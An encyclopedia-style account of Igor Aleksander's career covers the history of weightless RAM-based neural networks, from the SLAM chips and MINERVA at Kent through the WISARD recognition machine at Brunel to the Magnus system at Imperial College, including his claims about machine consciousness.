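# Igor Aleksander's career, from the WISARD recognition machine to machine consciousness

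## Education and first learning circuits, 1937–1974

Igor Aleksander (born 26 January 1937) is an electrical engineer who built learning machines out of computer memory and later argued that artificial neural networks could explain consciousness and might have a form of it. He became head of Electrical Engineering and Gabor Professor of Neural Systems Engineering at Imperial College London. He used a small memory circuit that acts as a nerve cell throughout his work, from the chips of the 1960s to his models of the mind.

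### From Zagreb to Queen Mary College

Aleksander came from Zagreb, then in the Kingdom of Yugoslavia. He went to school in Italy and South Africa and took his degree at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. He arrived in Britain in the late 1950s, planning to do research under Colin Cherry, an Imperial College engineer who studied human communication. Instead he joined Standard Telephones and Cables, a telecommunications manufacturer, and then moved to Queen Mary College, part of the University of London.

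It is unclear whether Aleksander completed his PhD at Queen Mary before or after he became a lecturer there. The IT History Society's *Igor Aleksander* records only that he completed the PhD. According to fuller accounts, he gained the doctorate first and became a lecturer in 1961, but his thesis, "Decimal array logic", is dated 1966. If both dates are right, he taught for about five years before he had the degree.

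Aleksander's doctorate was in computer design, but the subject did not keep his interest. In an interview with the broadcaster Barbara Myers, printed in The Independent's *Network*, he recalled that early in his studies the brain had struck him as far more competent than the electronics he was learning about. Work in industry then led him into computing, where he found that "fairly classical design of computers wasn't all that exciting". He looked for other forms of computing and settled on neural networks, reasoning as an engineer that people understand how a thing works by making it. He gave this account decades later, and it may be neater than what happened, because his first learning circuits grew out of a problem in logic design.

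### A neuron made of memory

An artificial neuron is a device, or a few lines of code, that takes in several signals and gives out one, in rough imitation of a nerve cell. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the standard kind in 1943. Each input is 0 or 1 and has a weight, a number that is positive if the input pushes the neuron towards firing and negative if it holds the neuron back. The neuron adds the weights of the inputs that are 1 and fires (outputs 1) if the total reaches a threshold, θ. Some later versions can be trained by adjusting the weights.

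Aleksander's neuron is a random access memory (RAM) node, which stores bits instead of weights. A RAM keeps a value at each of many numbered locations, and each location's number is its address. In a RAM node, the inputs form the address. A node with n inputs has 2ⁿ locations with one bit in each, and it outputs the bit stored at the current address. To train the node, one applies an input and writes the desired output at the address that input forms.

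The difference shows in the exclusive-or function, which gives a 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A RAM node with two inputs stores this function in four locations, while a threshold neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ has to meet four conditions at once to compute it.

| Inputs | Bit in the RAM node | Condition on the threshold neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | θ > 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
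| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

The two middle rows together give w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so the last row is impossible and no choice of weights works. Geometrically, the four input pairs are the corners of a square, and a threshold neuron can only divide the square with one straight line, which cannot separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. Aleksander, De Gregorio and colleagues, in *A brief introduction to Weightless Neural Systems* (2009), list among the RAM node's advantages that it does not have this limit. A RAM node can store all 16 possible functions of two binary inputs, while a threshold neuron can perform 14 of them.

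The drawback of this freedom is that a RAM node, on its own, memorizes and cannot generalize. Its locations are independent, so if one teaches a four-input node the right answer at fifteen addresses, the sixteenth still holds whatever it held before. A threshold neuron, by contrast, uses the same weights for every input, so training it on some patterns also determines its answers to others. Making the RAM node bigger doesn't help, because even a six-by-six grid of black and white squares allows 2³⁶ patterns, about 69 billion, and each would need its own location.

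### Bledsoe and Browning, and the SLAM

Two Americans, Woody Bledsoe and Iben Browning, had published a way round both difficulties in 1959. Glover (1978) describes their method in *An adaptive computing system*, a doctoral thesis that Aleksander supervised. The method divides the points of an image at random into groups of n, called n-tuples. During training, the program records which combinations of black and white occur in each group for each class of pattern. It then assigns an unknown pattern to the class with which it shares the most combinations. Bledsoe and Browning used a computer with 36-bit words, which gave them one bit for each letter and numeral. They took the points in pairs, so that each pair selected one of four words.

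The program generalizes by accepting new combinations of the pieces it was trained on. Suppose that a 36-point image is split into 12 triples and that the training set for a class has two patterns, which differ in every triple. Any pattern that matches one or the other in each triple gets the full score of 12. There are 2¹², or 4,096, such patterns, including the two used in training. A pattern that combines parts of two letter As may not itself be an A. Larger groups make the test stricter but require more training examples.

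Aleksander adopted the random groups of points and the counting of matches, but he replaced the table inside a general-purpose computer with small circuits, one for each group, that stored the group's answers.

He came to that circuit from logic design. In 1966 he was working on universal logic circuits, which can perform any function of their inputs when their control lines are set correctly. He wanted a circuit that would find the settings itself. One scheme tried every possible function until an error signal stopped. There are 65,536 functions of four binary inputs and more than four billion of five, and Glover puts the scheme's practical limit below five inputs. A better scheme fixed the control lines one at a time and needed only 2ⁿ steps for n inputs.

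This work led to the Stored Logic Adaptive Microcircuit, or SLAM. Aleksander and colleagues trace it to a paper of August 1966, while Glover cites a 1967 report by Aleksander, Albrow and Noble for the first working microcircuit. The idea probably dates from 1966 and the working chip from 1967. The first device, the SLAM-8, had three inputs and stored eight bits. Its makers prepared the masks by hand, and only 13 chips in a batch of 100 were usable. These ran at no more than 50,000 cycles a second. Glover designed the SLAM-8's successor, the four-input SLAM-16, with the firm Integrated Photomatrix in early 1970. About 69 per cent of those chips passed their tests, and they ran at up to a million cycles a second.

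A SLAM was almost identical to a RAM with one-bit words. The only difference Glover finds is that a SLAM could set or clear all its locations at once. The likeness was hard to see in the 1960s, when most computer memories were planes of magnetic cores that delivered whole words. Intel's first suitable memory chips reached the market in mid-1970, after the first SLAM-16 samples. Six years later, an ordinary memory chip held 256 times as much as a SLAM-16, worked five times faster and cost half as much. The SLAM-16 was obsolete, and anyone could build the same networks from standard memory chips.

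### Networks with feedback

Aleksander had moved to the University of Kent at Canterbury in 1968 as reader in electronics, a senior post below professor. One of his doctoral students there, Fairhurst, compared SLAM networks with people. *The Dynamics of Learning in some Digital Networks* (Fairhurst, 1973) describes how 16 volunteers looked at slightly altered copies of a random pattern on a six-by-six grid, then scored other patterns for likeness to them. For comparison, Fairhurst and Aleksander calculated the responses of a network of nine four-input SLAMs with a total of 144 bits of storage.

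After five training patterns, the network clearly separated copies with two changed squares from patterns with 22 changed squares, while the volunteers still confused some of them. The volunteers improved with more training, but the network would have failed, because each new pattern added more 1s to its memory until any pattern scored high. The two men had picked the network size that best fitted the human scores, so the similarity in results is weak evidence about brains.

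They were more interested in what happened at the end, when the volunteers tried to draw the original pattern, which nobody had shown them. Two drew it perfectly and most of the rest came within ten squares. A network that only produces a score cannot do this. Fairhurst concluded that it needed feedback, so that its outputs returned as its next inputs. Aleksander had already tried such a connection in 1968 with Ebrahim Mamdani, later well known for his work on fuzzy control.

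Fairhurst studied a network of 36 three-input SLAMs, one for each square of the grid, entirely in simulation on a Honeywell DDP-516 minicomputer. At each tick of a clock, the 36 outputs formed a new pattern, which went back to the input. A system like this has a finite number of states, and each state determines the next, so it must eventually settle into one stable pattern or a repeating cycle. He trained the network on unlabelled, rough versions of a T and an H. Each SLAM learned to reproduce one square of the incoming pattern. The training was meant to make Ts and Hs end in different cycles.

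Two training patterns could present the same triple to a SLAM but require different outputs, in which case the later pattern overwrote the earlier one. Fairhurst fixed most of this with two changes. He combined the feedback with the original input through OR gates, so that every black square of the input stayed black while the network cycled. He also introduced "aging", which cut the number of SLAMs still open to training from 36 to 18, 9, 5 and finally 2 on successive passes through the training set. He then tested all 630 patterns that differ from the T by two squares and the 630 that differ from the H by two squares. The network reduced these 1,260 inputs to 234 final states, and no variant of the T ended in the same state as a variant of the H.

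In a more striking test, he removed the input. The trained network then settled into one of only seven cycles, three typical of Ts and four of Hs. Every H led to an H cycle, but so did 72 of the Ts, about 11 per cent. An earlier conference paper by Fairhurst and Aleksander had reported no such errors in 28 test patterns, so the full count weakens the claim somewhat. An untrained network had just two cycles, but Ts and Hs led to them in nearly the same proportions. Random wiring was therefore enough to produce a small number of cycles, and training linked them to the letters.

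Fairhurst called the lasting cycles a long-term memory, and the hold of the current input a short-term one. He also trained the network on a bar that crossed the grid in three frames. The network followed the sequence even when he badly distorted the middle frame, but lost the pattern when he ran the frames backwards. In a trial with three classes, many inputs again led to few final states, but he left open how many classes a network could learn and whether it could handle real handwriting.

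The boldest statement of these ideas is a joint paper of 1972, "An automaton with brain-like properties", which Fairhurst reprinted at the back of his thesis. He and Aleksander treat the brain as an automaton, a machine whose next internal state depends on its present state and its input:

q(t + 1) = δ(q(t), i(t))

Here q is the internal state, i the input, and δ the logic that learning alters. The machine recognises a pattern when its state enters a region formed by earlier exposure to that pattern. In recall, the input goes blank, as if the eyes had closed, and the state drifts towards a less exact version of what was there before. The paper imagines an infant machine that hears its own babble, links it to its mother's face and comes to say "mah-mah" when it sees her. It describes attention as "probably the most baffling of all brain activities" and offers only a sketch of it. The simulations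 support the claims about stable states and cycles, but the talking infant is a thought experiment, which the paper admits is over-simplified. The paper already contains an internal state that resembles what the machine has sensed, which is the principle of the general neural units that Aleksander developed in the 1990s.

### MINERVA

Simulation was slow, so the group also built a large machine, MINERVA, with 1,280 SLAM-16 chips on 256 cards. On each card, four chips side by side fed their outputs to a fifth. The Honeywell computer supplied the patterns and read the answers. In *A Digital Learning System For Tracking Pattern Features* (1973), Reeves, another of Aleksander's Kent students, found that MINERVA was about 50 times faster than simulation.

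Its weak point was the wiring. Patch panels would have required 6,656 handmade connections that no program could change, so Glover made the connections in software instead. By his figures, the chips could respond in about two millionths of a second, but passing data to and from the computer took about five thousandths of a second, and working out the connections in software took 0.16 seconds.

Reeves's network learned from a human operator how to move a small viewing window across a television image, following the lines of a drawing. He also measured how much the most recent training pattern affected a network's responses. When he trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, the last pattern shifted its responses by about 20 per cent, enough to blur the distinction between the two classes. Training a random sixteenth of the network at a time cut the shift to one or two per cent, but the network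 then needed about 100 pairs of examples instead of ten.

The Science Museum Group dates MINERVA to 1971, which is plausible because production SLAM-16s were available from July 1970. Aleksander's group almost certainly built it at Kent, because Reeves used it for his 1973 Kent thesis and Aleksander did not join Brunel University until 1974. Glover, who designed MINERVA, ran it from the computer in Kent's electronics laboratories, and he thanks Brunel for allowing the research to continue.

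John Stonham, later one of the three inventors of the WISARD machine, used a single layer of RAM nodes without feedback to sort the mass spectra of chemical compounds into 42 classes. By 1975 he had reached 99 per cent accuracy, the best practical result that Glover reports from this line of work. Aleksander had by then left Kent for a chair at Brunel.

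## Brunel University and the WISARD machine, 1974–1984

Aleksander took up his chair at Brunel, in Uxbridge, west London, in 1974. Memory chips were becoming cheap enough for a much larger machine than MINERVA, and by 1981 his group had one that learned to recognise objects through a television camera. They called it WISARD, for Wilkie, Stonham and Aleksander's Recognition Device.

### Who built it

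In 1979, John Stonham and Aleksander published a guide to pattern recognition with random-access memories that reviewed 12 years of research. Khaki (2013) reports in *Weightless Neural Networks for Face and Pattern Recognition* that they recommended the method as a research tool because it needs no prior theory of the data and might reveal unsuspected relationships. In *Applications of N-tuple sampling and genetic algorithms to speech recognition*, Badii, Binstead and colleagues credit the pair with first proposing the scheme that WISARD put into hardware.

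Bruce Wilkie reportedly designed and built the machine as his doctoral project, with backing from Aleksander and Stonham. His name comes first in the acronym, which fits that account, but only that order makes the acronym sound like "wizard". The Science Museum Group's *CRS WISARD and key* also credits Eric Conant but doesn't describe Conant's role.

### How it worked

WISARD has one discriminator, a set of RAM nodes, for each class of pattern. It first converts the camera picture into a grid of black and white points. A random map then assigns each point to one of the n-tuples that address the RAM nodes. The map stays fixed, because a picture has to produce the same addresses in testing as in training.

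Every location starts at 0. To train a discriminator, the operator shows the machine examples of one class, and for each example the machine writes a 1 at the current address of every node in that discriminator. To classify a new picture, it reads the bit at the current address of every node in every discriminator. Each discriminator's score is the number of its nodes that output 1, and the highest score wins. Aleksander and colleagues give a measure of how clear the win is:

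confidence = (highest score − second score) / highest score

For an image of four by four points, with n = 4, each discriminator has four RAM nodes with 16 locations each, or 64 bits in all. Training discriminator A on one picture writes a 1 in each node. If the same picture returns, all four nodes output 1 and the score is 4. If one point changes, three nodes receive the same addresses and still output 1. The fourth receives a new address and outputs 0, reducing the score to 3, unless another training picture has put a 1 there. If A scores 3 and discriminator B, trained on a different class, scores 1, A wins with a confidence of (3 − 1)/3, or 2/3.

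The operator can also set minimum levels for the top score and its lead over the other scores. *The Design and Application of Associative Memories for Scene Analysis* (Austin, 1986), a Brunel thesis, describes a rule that accepts a classification only if both are high enough. Without such a rule, the machine would assign every object to one of its classes.

### Choosing n

The machine becomes stricter as n grows. If a discriminator has learned a single picture and a new picture matches it at a fraction s of its points, the share of nodes that respond is about sⁿ, because a node outputs 1 only if all n of its points match. Memory also depends on n. An image of I points needs I/n nodes with 2ⁿ locations each, or (I/n)·2ⁿ bits per discriminator.

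The table shows the results of both formulas for an image of 512 by 512 points. The test picture matches the training picture from its own class at 90 per cent of the points and the one from a rival class at 70 per cent.

| n | Memory per discriminator | Score of own class | Score of rival class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 kilobytes | 81% | 49% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 128 kilobytes | 66% | 24% | 0.63 |
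| 8 | 1 megabyte | 43% | 6% | 0.87 |
| 16 | 128 megabytes | 19% | 0.3% | 0.98 |

With a small n, the machine generalizes, giving high scores to pictures that differ a good deal from its training set, including many from the wrong class. A large n makes it separate the classes sharply but respond weakly to anything new.

Austin considers the two extreme values of n. If n is 1, each node records only whether its point has ever been black and whether it has ever been white, so after a few varied examples of the letters O and Q, the two discriminators respond alike. If n equals the number of points in the image, the discriminator is a single RAM node and cannot generalize at all.

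Too much training saturates a discriminator, filling it with 1s, and this happens sooner when n is small. The same problem limited Fairhurst's network at Kent. Saturation makes moving objects hard to handle, because WISARD recognises a pattern only in positions it was trained on, and training it on many positions fills the memory faster.

### The real machine

According to Khaki, WISARD took in images of 512 by 512 points and had up to 16 discriminators. In *Higher Order Adaptive Networks*, Stonham, Wilkie and Masih (1987) wrote that n was typically 8 and ranged from 2 to 16. Sixteen discriminators covering the whole image at n = 8 would have needed 16 megabytes, an enormous memory for 1981. The experiments Stonham and colleagues published in 1987 used smaller windows, the largest 384 by 182 points.

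Each WISARD discriminator read its nodes one after another, using pseudo-random addresses generated by shift registers. All the discriminators ran in parallel, so adding a class did not slow the machine down. Badii and colleagues explain that hard-wiring a random map at that resolution, so that all the nodes could be read at once, was impractical, and that the extra speed would have been useless because no camera could supply pictures fast enough.

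Sources differ on WISARD's speed. Badii and colleagues calculate a minimum of about 70 milliseconds per picture at full resolution, or 14 pictures a second, and Austin reports 12 training or test operations a second. But Badii and colleagues also say the commercial version ran at television frame rates, which in Britain meant 25 pictures a second. Smaller windows may explain the difference. The lower figures fit Stonham and colleagues' report that training took 200 to 400 images and a few tens of seconds, since that many images would take 17 to 33 seconds at 12 a second. Badii and colleagues give a smaller training set, typically 25 to 50 patterns for each class.

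### Faces, and a name to avoid

WISARD became known for recognising faces, which Aleksander had not expected. In *Master of the thinking machines*, his interview with Barbara Myers for The Independent, he recalled that a BBC journalist asked whether the machine would be able to do it, and he said never. One of his students overheard, tried it, and found that it could. Aleksander did not name the student. It may have been Wilkie, since Austin lists a 1983 work by Wilkie among the early studies of faces with this method, but that is a guess.

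Aleksander explained that WISARD needed only examples of faces, while a conventional program needed someone to work out in advance how to tell them apart, for instance by measuring the distance between the eyes and from eye to nose. He thought the conventional approach would take forever and still fail.

Aleksander and his colleagues called the machine an "adaptive pattern recogniser" rather than a neural network because, he said, people then saw neural networks as "a lunatic fringe activity". The field had lost much of its standing after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks of threshold neurons could not solve certain problems, including exclusive-or.

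The publications of the time support his account. The title of the 1979 guide mentions random-access memories, and *WISARD*, a trade paper by Aleksander, Thomas and Bowden (1984), describes the method in its abstract as "statistical pattern classification". Not everyone was as cautious, even at Brunel. For a master's dissertation there, *Neural Network Theories and Their Simulation*, Beautement (1984) simulated WISARD and two other neural networks on an IBM personal computer, and trained the WISARD simulation on faces, bars and shapes from a small digital camera. Beautement admired the hardware machine's speed and robustness but found it "difficult to see in neuronal terms".

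### Tests of the method

Stonham stayed at Brunel after Aleksander left in 1984, and his 1987 experiments with Wilkie and Masih show where WISARD had trouble. They trained it on playing cards from ace to eight, which had to be upright but could lie anywhere in the window. The cards are hard to tell apart because they are mostly white, with detail in as little as 2 per cent of the image, and cards of neighbouring value look alike. When trained on a card in many positions, a discriminator could learn so many addresses that it also gave the maximum score to a similar card, and random noise then decided which card's discriminator won.

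To fix this, they added a second WISARD, which learned to recognise the whole bar chart of the first machine's scores instead of relying on the longest bar. Even when the longest bar was wrong, a card usually produced a chart of the right general shape, so the second machine could correct the error. The second machine also saved memory, because it allowed the first to work with n = 2, which needs two bits per image point instead of the 32 needed at n = 8. For banknotes, which have much more detail, the second stage increased confidence only slightly, but the system still recognised notes that had moved a long way or had noise added. Stonham and colleagues published sample charts but no error rates, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

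The useful figures for faces come from the 1990s, when many researchers tested their programs on 400 photographs from the Olivetti laboratory in Cambridge, ten of each of 40 people. They usually trained on five pictures per person and tested on the other five. The ordinary n-tuple method got 14 per cent wrong, compared with 10 per cent for eigenfaces, a standard statistical method of the time.

Khaki got far better results at Brunel with a descendant of WISARD that works on shades of grey. WISARD uses a brightness threshold to make each point black or white, so a change in lighting can alter the picture completely. Khaki's program takes five points at a time and ranks them by brightness. Their order, one of 120 possibilities, replaces the binary address and stays the same if the whole scene gets brighter.

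| Database | People | Pictures per person (training / test) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T (formerly Olivetti) | 40 | 9 / 1 | 100% |
| Essex Faces94 | 152 | 15 / 3–5 | 100% |
| Essex Grimace | 18 | 15 / 5 | 100% |
| JAFFE | 10 | 10–12 / the rest | 100% |
| MIT-CBCL | 10 | 100 / 100 | 99.9% |

These conditions were favourable. Because the program could not find a face within a larger scene, Khaki left out databases with varied backgrounds or large changes of camera position, including Labelled Faces in the Wild, a collection of everyday photographs from the internet. The AT&T result comes from only 40 test pictures, and Khaki trained on nine pictures per person, while others had mostly used five. On the MIT set, Khaki compares the 99.9 per cent with about 88 per cent for the database's creators. But they had trained on computer-generated views of each head, while Khaki trained on half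 of the test photographs, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is better.

The MIT pictures did allow a controlled test of the random map. When Khaki took neighbouring points in rows instead of scattered ones, with everything else the same, the number of errors in 1,000 pictures rose from 1 to 36. The average lead of the right answer over its closest rival fell from 40 percentage points to 10.

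### Sale, users and museum

The British Technology Group, a public body that licensed inventions from universities, licensed WISARD to Computer Recognition Systems (CRS), which turned it into an industrial product. Sources disagree about when the product was launched. The 1984 trade paper by Aleksander, Thomas and Bowden describes it, and Khaki also says it was on sale by then, but Aleksander and colleagues, writing in 2009, put the commercial launch in 1986. The earlier date is more likely, because the trade paper was written at the time and the museum has a CRS machine that it dates to 1984.

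The trade paper promotes WISARD for rapid sorting and mentions research on tracking moving objects. In 1982 the machine was also proposed for classifying and retrieving pictures of works of art. Aleksander and colleagues report that the British police bought systems for face recognition and fingerprint processing, but the Science Museum Group mentions only the Home Office's interest in picking out faces from photographs of crime scenes. It adds that WISARD was in use for more than 20 years, including on banknotes and voice patterns.

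Sales were probably modest. Badii and colleagues call hardware applications of the n-tuple method "rather sparse" and count the commercial WISARD as one of the few. By then an ordinary processor could run the method in software fast enough for many jobs. Binstead and Stonham built a printed-character reader that way, and Badii and colleagues also ran their speech experiments in software. On 16 similar-sounding words from a single speaker, the n-tuple method did better than dynamic time warping, a standard technique that stretches one recording to match another, and took much less computing time.

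Two of the machines are now in the Science Museum's collection. The one from 1981 measures 1.84 by 1.11 by 0.58 metres and weighs 302 kilograms. The museum catalogues it as a "CRS WISARD", but it is probably the Brunel original, since Stonham and colleagues use that name only for the later commercial model. It has been on show in the museum's mathematics gallery. The 1984 model is only about half a metre in each direction. The Science Museum Group's *CRS WISARD AI computer with sign* records that it came with a cardboard sign reading "The Wisard Image Recognising System", which again does not mention neural networks.

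### Was it the first?

The Science Museum Group's *Artificial intelligence (neural network) computer built for pattern recognition 1981 (WISARD)* calls the machine one of the first neural networks ever made. That is wrong by about 20 years. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory demonstrated Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, a hardware neural network that recognised patterns, in 1960. It took in patterns through 400 photocells and adjusted its weights with motor-driven variable resistors. Aleksander's MINERVA was also ten years older than WISARD. Aleksander told Myers that WISARD was "probably one of the first" pattern recognisers to use neural techniques, which is more cautious but still generous.

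In a 2009 paper, Aleksander and colleagues made the narrower claim that WISARD was the first neural network machine to be patented and produced commercially. This is plausible, since the Perceptron and MINERVA were both research machines. But Aleksander was one of WISARD's inventors, and the paper does not compare it with any earlier product.

Khaki also calls WISARD the first automatic face recognition system, but Takeo Kanade had already written a program at Kyoto University that identified people from photographs, which he described in 1973. Khaki's other description of WISARD, as the first attempt to recognise faces in real time, is easier to defend.

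### Later hardware

Networks with weights overtook the n-tuple method, but they need a great deal of arithmetic. ResNet-50, an image recognition network from 2015, performs 3.9 billion multiplications and additions for each picture. A RAM node only looks up a bit, which makes it attractive for small devices with little power. Susskind, Arora and colleagues designed a modern version of WISARD for such devices, called BTHOWeN (pronounced "Beethoven"), in *Weightless Neural Networks for Efficient Edge Inference* (2022).

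BTHOWeN keeps the discriminators and the random map, and its main changes address weaknesses that the Brunel group knew well. Most locations in a large RAM node stay empty, so Susskind and colleagues use hashing, which fits many possible addresses into a small memory but can cause an occasional false match. To limit saturation, they count how often each address occurs in training and ignore those that occur too rarely. Stonham and colleagues had used similar counts in networks with feedback in 1987 to stop the latest training pattern from overwriting earlier ones.

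Susskind and colleagues also replace the single brightness threshold with several, so that a larger value switches on more bits, like mercury rising in a thermometer. Austin reports that Aleksander and a colleague named Wilson had already compared ways of feeding grey levels to RAM nodes in 1985, and found this thermometer code more reliable than splitting the binary number into separate bits.

Across nine test datasets, BTHOWeN made 41 per cent fewer errors on average than the best earlier weightless networks and was about half their size. Susskind and colleagues then built it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. It used 79 per cent less energy than conventional multilayer networks of similar accuracy and responded in about a sixth of the time. It used over 98 per cent less energy than convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Weightless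 networks were still less accurate than the best deep networks on common image tasks, so Susskind and colleagues suggest using them where speed and low power matter more, such as for a quick first check, with a larger network run only when necessary.

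## Imperial College and the Magnus system, 1984–2002

Aleksander left Brunel in 1984 to become Professor of the Management of Information Technology at Imperial College London, where he had once planned to study under Colin Cherry. By the early 1990s his group there had built Magnus, a network that could show on a screen what it had recognised, and he had begun to argue that such a system could have an artificial consciousness.

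### Posts and honors

In 1988 Aleksander became Gabor Professor of Neural Systems Engineering, a chair named after Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography. He held the chair until he retired in 2002. *Seven Decades of Discovery*, a timeline in Imperial's student newspaper, *Felix*, also dates the appointment to 1988.

He was also head of Electrical Engineering. He seems to have taken that post in 1988 too, but it is unclear when he left it. Short biographies tend to imply that he led the department for all 14 years of his professorship, but the IT History Society gives those dates only for the chair. His byline in Times Higher Education's *The ghost in the machine* (1994) mentions only the professorship, which weakly suggests that he had stepped down as head by then. A more likely latest date is 1997, when he became Imperial's Pro-Rector for External Relations, since few people would run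 a department and hold a college-wide office at once.

The Royal Academy of Engineering elected Aleksander a fellow in 1988, and the Institution of Electrical Engineers gave him a medal in 2000. Imperial College London calls it the Lifetime Achievement Medal for Informatics, but the biography printed with his article *Reverse Engineering the Mind* in the engineering magazine Ingenia calls it the Outstanding Achievement Medal for Informatics. The year and the institution match, so these are almost certainly the same medal.

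### Helen Morton and a node that can be undecided

Aleksander developed much of the theory behind Magnus with Helen Morton, a researcher at Brunel. They wrote the textbook *An Introduction to Neural Computing* (1990) together, although Aleksander, Morton and other colleagues later mistakenly listed it under his name alone. Their second book, *Neurons and Symbols*, was out by February 1994, when Kevin Warwick reviewed it under the heading "Weightless brains". They were still publishing together in 2009.

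The technical work began with a limitation of WISARD's nodes, which cannot store a definite no. A node holds a 0 at every address that training has not reached, so a 0 means "not seen". In 1987 Aleksander and W. W. Kan published a node with a third value, u, for "undefined". Every address starts at u, and a node that reads a u outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability.

This made it possible to train several layers at once. The nodes form a pyramid, with the image at the base and a single node at the top. When a training pattern goes in, the untrained nodes produce random outputs. If the top node's output is right, each of these nodes stores its output. If it is wrong, the pattern goes in again and the nodes produce new random outputs. Nobody has to work out the correct outputs for the nodes inside the pyramid. But nodes with few inputs fill up quickly, as they did in the Kent and Brunel machines,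 and the pyramid can run out of memory before the end of the training set.

A node with a u still could not generalize. In 1990 Aleksander added "spreading", in which each untrained address takes the value of the trained address nearest to it in Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two addresses differ. If the nearest trained addresses hold different values, the untrained address stays at u.

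Suppose a four-input node learns to output 0 at address 0000 and 1 at address 1111. The four addresses with a single 1 are closer to 0000, so they take the value 0, and the four with three 1s take the value 1. The six addresses with two 1s are equally far from both and stay undefined. The two examples therefore set ten of the 16 locations, while in an ordinary RAM node they would set only two. A designer can also limit spreading to a set distance, so that the node still outputs 0 or 1 at random for addresses unlike any in its training.

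### Feedback and iconic training

The general neural unit, which Aleksander and Morton published in 1991, is a single layer of these nodes with feedback. Each node reads randomly chosen points of the input image and randomly chosen outputs of the layer itself. The outputs at any moment are the network's state, and the next state depends on the present state and the input, as in the automaton that Aleksander and Fairhurst described in 1972.

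Training determines what the states look like. *Phenomenal Weightless Machines* (Aleksander and Morton, 2009) explains that each node has an extra "teaching" line, which carries the output the node should learn. In iconic training, the teaching lines carry the input picture, one point to each node, so each node learns to output the value of its point and together the nodes learn to reproduce the picture. The training is called "iconic" because the resulting state resembles the picture that caused it.

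A network of four nodes is enough to show how this repairs an incomplete pattern. Let the nodes have these connections:

| Node | Image points it reads | State points it reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |

We train the network on 1100 and 0011, setting the state to match the image each time. Node 1 reads 1110 for the first pattern and stores a 1, then reads 0001 for the second and stores a 0. The two patterns differ at every point, so each node's two training addresses differ in all four bits. After spreading, a node outputs the value it stored for whichever pattern matches at least three of its four inputs. If each pattern matches two, it outputs 0 or 1 at random.

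Now we apply 1000, the first pattern with a 1 missing, while the state is 0000. Nodes 2 and 4 correctly output 1 and 0, but nodes 1 and 3 have to guess. With the worst luck, the state evolves like this:

| Tick | State | Nodes that guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | – |
| 1 | 0110 | 1 and 3, both wrong |
| 2 | 0100 | 1, wrong again |
| 3 | 1100 | none |

Each correct output makes the other nodes more likely to be correct at the next tick. The full pattern returns by the third tick, or sooner if more of the guesses happen to be right, and it stays as long as the input does.

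If the input then goes blank, node 1 starts guessing again, because half of its inputs come from the image. Its errors can spread to the other nodes, and the pattern may fade. With three feedback inputs and one image input per node, the pattern would hold, but the network would respond less to a new picture. Aleksander and Morton (1991), in *General neural unit*, calculated how much feedback gives the best recall of learned images from distorted ones, and confirmed their predictions by experiment.

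The principle of iconic learning was older than Aleksander suggested when he called it a "discovery" in *Hume's internal bundle grows a few extra knots* (1996). Fairhurst's network at Kent had already learned in this way, and in 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of threshold neurons that restored stored patterns from fragments. The advance since Kent was the node's ability to generalize. If two training patterns contradict each other at some address, the location returns to u, so the later pattern no longer overwrites the earlier one.

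General neural units can also store sequences. In a later demonstration, Aleksander and Morton used a network of 144 by 144 nodes, each with 144 inputs from the picture and 144 from the state. They trained it on a series of pictures based on Betty, a crow at Oxford University that bent a wire into a hook, without being shown how, and used it to lift a food canister out of a jar. After training, the first picture alone made the network's state run through the whole series, which Aleksander and Morton interpret as imagining a future action. Unlike Betty, however, the network had been trained on the steps it produced.

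### Magnus

A large British research grant paid for Magnus. The system let users connect many general neural units in any arrangement, for instance to imitate the layout of brain areas. Imperial College London's *150 years of teaching, research and innovation* dates the system's demonstration to 1992. Aleksander explained in 1994 that the name stood for Multiple Automata of General Neural Units. Barry Dunmall, a colleague at Imperial, later turned the system into commercial software.

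Magnus was mainly a program, whereas WISARD was a cabinet of circuits. The abstract of *From WISARD to MAGNUS* describes this family of networks as "virtual neural machines" running on conventional processors. By 1997 Magnus had about a million nodes with some 100 inputs each, according to Times Higher Education's *Brainy Magnus sees a few of the options* (1997). A physical memory with 100 address lines would need 2¹⁰⁰ locations, or about 10³⁰, so the program must have simulated each RAM node by storing only the examples it was trained on and comparing new inputs with those.

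Aleksander explained the difference between the two machines with a face called Fred. WISARD could learn to answer "Fred" when it saw the face, but it could not answer the question "What does Fred look like?" Its memory held traces of the face scattered over hundreds or thousands of nodes, and it used them only to add up a score. Fairhurst had met the same limit at Kent.

In Magnus, each node's output represented a point of the picture, so the experimenters could display the network's state on a screen and see a face. Aleksander told The Independent that when Magnus recognised someone, "it actually visualises that face". A network of this kind can also produce a face from a name if it has learned the two together as a single pattern, because feedback can complete the pattern from the name alone.

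Aleksander acknowledged that if the human cortex were unfolded into a sheet about a metre square, Magnus would match an area perhaps a quarter the size of a thumbnail. In 1997 he estimated that the brain had 10,000 times as many neurons as Magnus, each with 6,000 to 7,000 inputs. Later counts put the brain at about 86 billion neurons, which makes the ratio more than eight times larger. He told Times Higher Education that "the mathematics says that the scaling between the two is fine", but the article does not include the mathematics. A result about recalling images may well hold at any size, but it is much less clear that results about language or a sense of self would, and he hoped to find these in Magnus too.

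### Hunger, thirst and free will

The group also gave Magnus simulated needs. When it was thirsty and could choose food or drink, it always chose drink. When it was neither hungry nor thirsty, nobody could predict its choice. Aleksander saw these unpredictable decisions as the development of "something like free will", in the words of Times Higher Education.

This is weak evidence. When two options suit the network equally well, random outputs from undefined locations, like those of nodes 1 and 3 in the example above, are enough to decide between them. Breaking ties is useful because a machine that can't do it may get stuck, but a coin toss also breaks ties, and a coin has no will. If the choice instead depended on some detail of Magnus's past that the experimenters had not tracked, it was unpredictable because they lacked that information.

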